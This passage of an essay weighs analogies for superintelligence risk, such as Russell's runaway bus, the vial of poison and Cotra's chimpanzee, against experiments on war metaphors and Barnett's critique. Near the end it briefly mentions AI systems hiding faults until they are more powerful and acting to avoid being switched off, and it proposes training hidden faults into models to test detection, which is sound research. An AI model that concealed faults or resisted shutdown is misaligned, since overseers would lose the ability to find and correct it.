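This finding may not apply directly to AI, for two reasons. Most participants already had views on climate change, and their belief in human-caused warming predicted their answers far better than anything in the article. Views on superintelligence may be easier to change. The researchers also combined urgency, concern about risks and willingness to pay into one measure of seriousness, so they could have missed a small effect on urgency alone.

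A survey described in the USC Schaeffer Center's *If You Want Americans to Pay Attention to Climate Change* (2024) found that stronger phrases such as "climate emergency" were no more persuasive than "climate change" and might be less so.

### Who responds to a metaphor

A metaphor that does little on average may still affect some people. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi, 2021) reports an experiment with 202 Italians in June 2020, as Italy came out of lockdown. Each participant read six short texts about the pandemic. About half read versions with military language, such as references to enemies and trenches, and the rest read neutral versions. After each text they chose three of six options, some of which suited a war, such as suspending civil liberties. The military group made an average of 3.37 warlike choices out of a possible 18,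 and the neutral group made 3.04.

A difference that small could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect. The published averages and spreads are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 0.3 fewer warlike choices to 0.9 more. Among people who read the military version, those further to the political right made more warlike choices. The researchers explored many possible influences, so this link needs confirmation.

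An analogy can also frighten people without making them more willing to act or support a policy. In the United States, Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025), in *The climate battle in America*, found that war metaphors for climate change alarmed Republicans, but that Democrats were more likely to act. Lancaster University's *The climate battle in America* adds that anxiety rose in both parties.

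Familiarity with a danger also seems to matter. Liu and Chen tested messages about telephone and online fraud in China in two experiments, with 547 and 604 people. Describing fraud in terms of war made it seem more severe only in the second experiment, which used a short message with a single metaphorical word, and only to people who had no experience of fraud, personally or through someone close to them. The bus and vial analogies are also short, and nobody has experience of superintelligence. If this result holds up, conditions are close to ideal for the two analogies to make the danger seem more severe.

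Their review of earlier research also describes an experiment with an image much like the bus. When researchers compared a company's bankruptcy to a car crash, readers blamed its chief executive more than when they read a plain account. The effect was weaker among people who felt confident in their knowledge of bankruptcies. Readers seem to have made one of Gentner's candidate inferences, that because cars have drivers, somebody must have been driving badly. The bus may encourage the same inference about AI, where competition between companies and countries makes it much harder to say who is in control.

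These mixed results fit the view in *War metaphors in public discourse* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2018) that the effects of war metaphors depend on context and that blanket judgments about them are misguided.

### What nobody has measured

There is fair evidence that a full warning can change what people believe about AI in a single sitting. The evidence that a warning makes newcomers surer of their beliefs is weaker, since it comes from 15 people at one event. Judging by the climate and pandemic studies, an analogy on its own probably does much less, although even a tiny effect could matter when the analogy reaches millions of readers.

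There is almost no evidence about urgency, because none of the AI studies measured how much people think would be lost by acting later. The Harvard survey measured whether people think AI risk should be a priority, Hou and colleagues asked about AI's effect on society, and Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would prompt people to act. Someone might give a high answer to all three because she thinks disaster is likely, terrible or close. The bus analogy could be misleading people about how close disaster is without changing how likely they think it is, and no existing study would detect this.

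### How to test the bus and the vial

A direct test would give every participant the same short statement of the danger, with a probability and a time frame. One group would read nothing else, a second would also read the bus analogy, and a third would also read the vial analogy. A fourth would also read a plain passage of the same length, in case any extra text about a danger makes it seem worse.

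The researchers would also vary the facts. Some participants would read that the chance of disaster is 10 percent, and others that it is 50 percent. Some would read that the disaster would come in about five years, and others in about 50 years. Varying the facts matters because an analogy might make people respond less to them without much changing their average level of concern.

All participants would then answer a separate question about each of the five things a warning can convey, from the probability of disaster to what people would give up by stopping. Because the claim in the vial analogy is conditional, researchers should ask for both the probability of disaster if somebody builds superintelligence and the overall probability of disaster. To measure urgency, they could ask how much the danger would grow if governments waited five years to act.

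This is a demanding test of the vial analogy, because the analogy describes a liquid that everyone knows is deadly, while the statement beside it gives a risk of only 10 percent. If people who read only the statement answered 10 percent and people who also read about the vial answered 40 percent, the analogy would have led people to overestimate the stated risk.

For the bus, the most revealing result would be about time. Suppose participants rate the harm of a five-year delay from 0 to 100. These results are invented:

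| | Disaster in about 5 years | Disaster in about 50 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Statement and bus | 75 | 70 | 5 |

In this example, the bus analogy barely changes the answers of people who were told that the danger is near, but it makes a distant danger feel almost as pressing as a near one. Its critics should worry about that error. If the analogy instead widened the gap between the two groups' answers, it would help people see how much depends on the distance to the cliff.

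Such an experiment would need roughly 3,000 people in each of the two groups compared to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the climate study. It would need more to detect a change in the gap between near and distant dangers. Researchers should ask about prior familiarity before anyone reads the warning, and repeat the questions a month later. The Harvard survey and the experiment by Hou and colleagues recorded people's views only immediately after the warning, when any effect was probably strongest.

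## The dispute over using analogies for AI risk at all

No published experiment shows whether the bus or the vial analogy misleads people, but some writers on AI think the field should rely much less on such analogies. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, wrote that he disliked most of the ones he had seen. The post, which he published before he co-founded Mechanize, drew long replies on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong.

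Barnett's ten examples include Russell's comparison of advanced AI to a superior alien species and Geoffrey Hinton's comparison to nuclear weapons. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that predicting AI is a little like predicting how octopuses will behave before they exist, when we can study only their ancestor, the sea snail. Barnett accepts that such comparisons can explain an idea, but he objects that listeners often mistake them for arguments and that speakers often intend them that way.

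### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra told Wiblin that training an AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when small, but as an adult it could tear off its owner's face, however well she raised it. Barnett asks why Cotra chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever, and suggests that the dog would have undermined her thesis. The chimpanzee example shows that a well-treated creature can turn on the people who raised it, but it gives no reason to think that AI probably will.

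Barnett thinks such images also leave listeners with "a detailed-yet-false picture" of how AI will behave. The images seem to describe a specific, credible model of future AI when nobody has one.

Barnett makes the same complaint about Soares's comparison of AI training to evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. He asks why people don't compare training to what a person learns in a lifetime. He quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who points out that today's humans grew up in the modern world and learned from it, rather than being trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one.

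Barnett and two colleagues later gave a reason for preferring the comparison with human learning. Natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, which is used to train AI models, adjusts every parameter, so it should give developers much finer control. They add that a child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will reliably come to agree.

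This is a better use of analogy because it identifies a mechanism that could make the similarity matter. But the moneylending example is chosen as selectively as the chimpanzee one. Many children abandon the religion their parents raised them in.

### Finding every relevant example

Barnett distinguishes three uses of an analogy. It can explain a new concept, evoke a picture, or supply an example from a reference class, a set of similar cases used to estimate how often something happens. He doesn't object to the first two uses as long as nobody treats them as arguments. An example from a reference class can support a conclusion, but he considers it weak evidence until somebody has deliberately searched for all the relevant examples and worked out how often each outcome occurs.

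His own dispute over pets shows how difficult that is. One commenter replied that the golden retriever is the more selective choice, because people have domesticated very few species. Barnett answered that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, much as breeders select dogs, whereas researchers don't generally breed chimpanzees this way. Tameness is rare among all animals but common among those that people have bred for it over many generations, and neither reference class contains an animal more intelligent than its breeder.

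Barnett's later work doesn't always meet his standard either. When he and his co-founders argue that developers can make AI safe by fixing problems as they arise, they cite cars, planes and electricity. People still use these technologies partly because engineers made them safe enough. A full search would also include technologies that people gave up on, such as passenger airships filled with hydrogen. A list of successes can't show how often the method works, though this doesn't refute the argument.

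### Whether anyone can avoid analogies

Several people replied that nobody can think or communicate without analogies. Even someone who hears that AI runs on computer chips will understand this through her experience of other things that run on chips, which will mislead her in some ways. This is probably true, but Barnett wasn't proposing a ban on analogies, and the point can't justify any particular one. Even if every sentence relies on earlier experience, some mislead more than others, and people still have to choose between them.

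David Manheim objected more specifically to Barnett's description of his own expectations as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". He pointed out that "straightforward" is itself a metaphor, which implies that moving in a straight line is simpler or more natural than curving or jumping. He also asked what better method Barnett was offering, since the AI systems in question don't exist yet and can't be studied directly. The objection to "straightforward" looks stronger now than it did in 2024. If Amodei is right that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, progress has already departed from the earlier trend.

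Barnett expects AI systems to be "born directly into our society" and to fill "largely human-shaped holes" in it. He predicts that they will be everywhere, working with people and befriending hundreds of millions of them. A LessWrong commenter objected that this description makes readers think of children, who rarely grow up to kill everyone. The commenter argued that the same predictions about AI systems' numbers and friendships would have sounded sinister if Barnett had first described them as incomprehensible alien minds. The commenter considered this framing worse than an open analogy because readers might mistake it for a technical argument.

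Barnett answered that he had included the picture only to let readers compare his expectations with their own. He then added a paragraph saying the picture was deliberately evocative and not an argument. He said that anyone who found it misleading should be equally suspicious of the picture of AI as an alien.

So he was not being inconsistent, but the commenter was right that explicit analogies have an advantage. Someone who says "AI is like a child" has stated an assumption that others can challenge, whereas "born into our society" only implies much the same assumption.

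### Finding the disagreement

Another reply, from a commenter called RobertM, was that analogies compress a lot of information and so help people quickly find where they disagree. An analogy Barnett himself later used is a good test of this. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say that humanity is less like a ship's captain than like a "roaring stream" flowing into a valley. They say barriers can only delay the stream's arrival.

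*Water Above the Ocean* answers in the same terms, pointing out that plenty of water is in clouds, lakes and glaciers rather than the ocean, and that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The essay accepts that economic incentives pull strongly in one direction, but argues that how long the outcome takes and how it comes about still matter, as they did when the United States, Canada and India left British rule in very different ways. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) also rejects the idea that the outcome is fixed, and argues that people can influence which technologies arrive first.

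The stream analogy helped show where the two sides disagreed, but they needed historical evidence to settle the question. Barnett and colleagues cite failed attempts to restrict the printing press and strong encryption. They also discuss human cloning, which nobody has developed, and argue that it would take decades or centuries to bring much competitive advantage. This is closer to the search Barnett recommended because it includes a case that counts against their view.

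Chris Leong defended analogies on practical grounds. He wrote that most people need something concrete, so anyone who gave up analogies while opponents kept using them would lose the public debate. A LessWrong commenter asked Barnett for a short, vivid case without analogies. Barnett didn't have one, but hoped to publish a detailed model of the problem later. Leong may be exaggerating what people would lose by giving up analogies, since experiments on other subjects suggest that a metaphor adds little to a plain description. But a concrete example can help someone understand a danger even if it doesn't change how worried she is.

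### How to attack and defend an analogy

Two weeks after Barnett's post, utilistrutil (2024), in *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, invited people to contribute analogies to a shared spreadsheet, with points for and against each one. The pseudonymous writer's main example compares AI to cigarettes:

- governments are right to regulate cigarettes, because they may do more harm than good
- AI is like cigarettes in the relevant ways
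- so governments should regulate AI

A critic of the analogy between cigarettes and AI can deny that governments should regulate cigarettes, deny that AI is similar enough, or argue directly against regulating AI. If the two sides can't agree about cigarettes, the defender can switch to another product. If the critic objects that AI isn't addictive, the defender can answer that addiction is only one example of a risk people can't meaningfully consent to.

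That answer turns the analogy into the principle that governments should regulate products whose risks people can't meaningfully accept for themselves. The defender can apply this principle to AI without mentioning cigarettes. Utilistrutil thinks an analogy may still be worth keeping because it saves time, makes a conclusion easier to grasp or shows that two policies are inconsistent. It can also serve as evidence, but only if the speaker covers the whole reference class instead of picking favourable cases.

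Restating each argument without its analogy also shows how the bus differs from the vial. Without the bus, Russell's argument is that people heading for a disaster shouldn't count on an uncertain obstacle to stop them, which is still an argument against relying on a technical plateau. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning becomes "don't do something that will kill you" once the vial is removed. Nobody disagrees with that, so the whole dispute is about whether building superintelligence would kill us.

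Utilistrutil also warns that a weak analogy can put people off an idea for good, and prefers to save analogies for long conversations, where there is time to answer objections. Utilistrutil passes on a suggestion to use several, so that listeners don't think the case depends on any one of them. *Analysis of key AI analogies* lists many comparisons, who uses each one and what the two things have in common, but doesn't recommend any.

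### The case for plain talk

Analogies can obscure an argument even in a long discussion. In 2025 a student who had spent months reading about AI safety complained on LessWrong about a four-hour debate between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. The student wrote that Yudkowsky made some important points, but that metaphors obscured most of the discussion. Many of the metaphors compared advanced AI to the European settlers of America, who wanted gold and killed people who stood in their way. Members of the student's project group used comparisons like these as a reason to dismiss Yudkowsky's position.

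The student wanted Yudkowsky to rely on two plain claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals give a system similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If both are true, an AI could be dangerous to people without hating them.

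But descriptions that avoid analogies can be inaccurate too. The student's summary of the problem referred to the "utility functions" of current AI systems, and a commenter pointed out that these systems don't have utility functions in the technical sense. The student agreed and reworded it.

In the comments, the student also described explaining the danger to his or her father. After hearing the basic argument, the father concluded that powerful tools in the wrong hands were risky but not an existential threat. The student then said that people who build a highway through an anthill don't hate the ants but don't care about them. This helped because it corrected the father's assumption that somebody has to be malicious. A single conversation is weak evidence, but it suggests that an analogy is most useful after the plain argument, once the speaker knows what the listener has missed.

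### Which objections apply to the bus and the vial

Most of Barnett's examples, such as the alien, the octopus and the chimpanzee, suggest how an AI might think or behave. The bus and the vial are about what people should do when facing a threat, and nothing in either represents an AI's mind. His objections therefore apply to them unevenly.

His charge that analogies reveal almost nothing about how real AI systems work is true of the bus, but it leaves Russell's original argument intact. Russell was criticising how some researchers reason about risk, and his criticism would be equally valid if the danger were an asteroid. The charge does weaken the looser version, in which the bus is going over the cliff, because that is a prediction about AI and the analogy provides no evidence for it.

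The complaint that people choose analogies selectively applies fully to both the vial of poison and Cotra's chimpanzee. A speaker could replace the poison with an untested migraine treatment as easily as Cotra could have replaced the chimpanzee with a golden retriever.

The bus analogy also gives listeners a mistaken picture of the politics of AI, with one driver, one brake and almost nothing to lose by stopping. The vial suggests that the evidence is already conclusive. One of Barnett's critics argued that familiar comparisons are the most misleading, because everyone knows that they know nothing about aliens, whereas someone who compares future AI to today's chatbots may assume that it will behave like them. Barnett replied that "alien" often brings to mind a Hollywood species bent on extermination. If familiarity does make people overconfident, the vial should be more misleading than the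 alien, because everybody knows what poison does.

Barnett's remedy of finding all the relevant examples doesn't help much with the bus analogy, because nobody presents the bus as a representative example. A better remedy is to compare the analogy with a rival one.

### The bus and the ship

Leong suggested that writers who use an analogy should add a plausible alternative, then explain why theirs is better or where AI falls between the two. He thought Cotra's conversation with Wiblin came close to this, because Wiblin also raised the idea that AI is a tool, and Cotra offered Google Maps as an example. Barnett objected that well-informed optimists don't think of AI as being like Google Maps. Presenting two analogies is therefore fair only if the other side could accept the alternative.

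Suppose one analogy compares AI to a bus speeding downhill towards a cliff, and another compares it to a ship leaving port on a long voyage. The bus passengers have seconds to stop it. The ship will be at sea for months, and its crew expect leaks and storms, so they carry tools, charts and lifeboats. Someone who accepts the bus analogy should drop everything and stop the bus, while someone who accepts the ship analogy should keep sailing and look after the hull.

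| | Runaway bus | Ship on a long voyage |
|---|---|---|
| When serious danger could come | Within seconds | At any time over several months |
| Whether people can fix faults on the way | No | Usually |
| What stopping costs | A few minutes | The voyage and its cargo |
| What delay in acting costs | Possibly everything | Usually little |

Barnett and colleagues reject the idea that humanity has a captain, but they could accept the rest of the ship analogy because they expect people to find and correct faults along the way. They compare this gradual correction to genetically engineering people to be more intelligent, which would take many generations to produce anyone who could defeat everyone else.

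The choice between the ship and the bus depends mainly on whether people have more time between noticing a serious fault and suffering irreversible harm than they need to fix it. Suppose a fault becomes visible when a system has an eighth of the capability it would need to do such harm, and a repair takes a year. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has a single scale that measures this. Capability would have to double three times to reach the dangerous level. If it doubles every six months, people have 18 months to make the repair, and the ship is the better analogy. If it doubles every two months, they have only six months, and the bus is the better analogy.

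The fault is the same in both cases, so faster progress alone can make the bus a better analogy than the ship. But if AI also speeds up safety research, the repair might take four months instead of twelve, and the ship analogy would fit again. Evidence that AI is accelerating therefore isn't enough to decide which analogy fits. We also need to know whether repairs are getting faster at the same rate.

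Some faults may not become visible in time. The improvements from GPT-1 to GPT-5 and the break-in at Hugging Face are evidence only about faults that people noticed, not about any that a system might hide until it was more powerful. Researchers could train hidden faults into models and measure how often other researchers find them. A success rate that held up as models became more capable would favour the ship analogy, while a falling rate would favour the bus.

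AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people will be slow to adopt advanced AI. The disagreement matters mainly for faults that appear in ordinary use, because slow adoption would leave more time to find them.

If humanity is like a stream and nobody can choose its destination, neither vehicle analogy seems to fit. But Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay the water. In the example with six months' warning and a year-long repair, a delay of a little over six months would leave enough time to finish the repair.

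Pairing two analogies can make their conclusions look equally likely. Someone who thinks the ship analogy is nine times as likely to be right as the bus analogy should say so, because even a 10 percent chance of being on the bus is a good reason to check the brakes.
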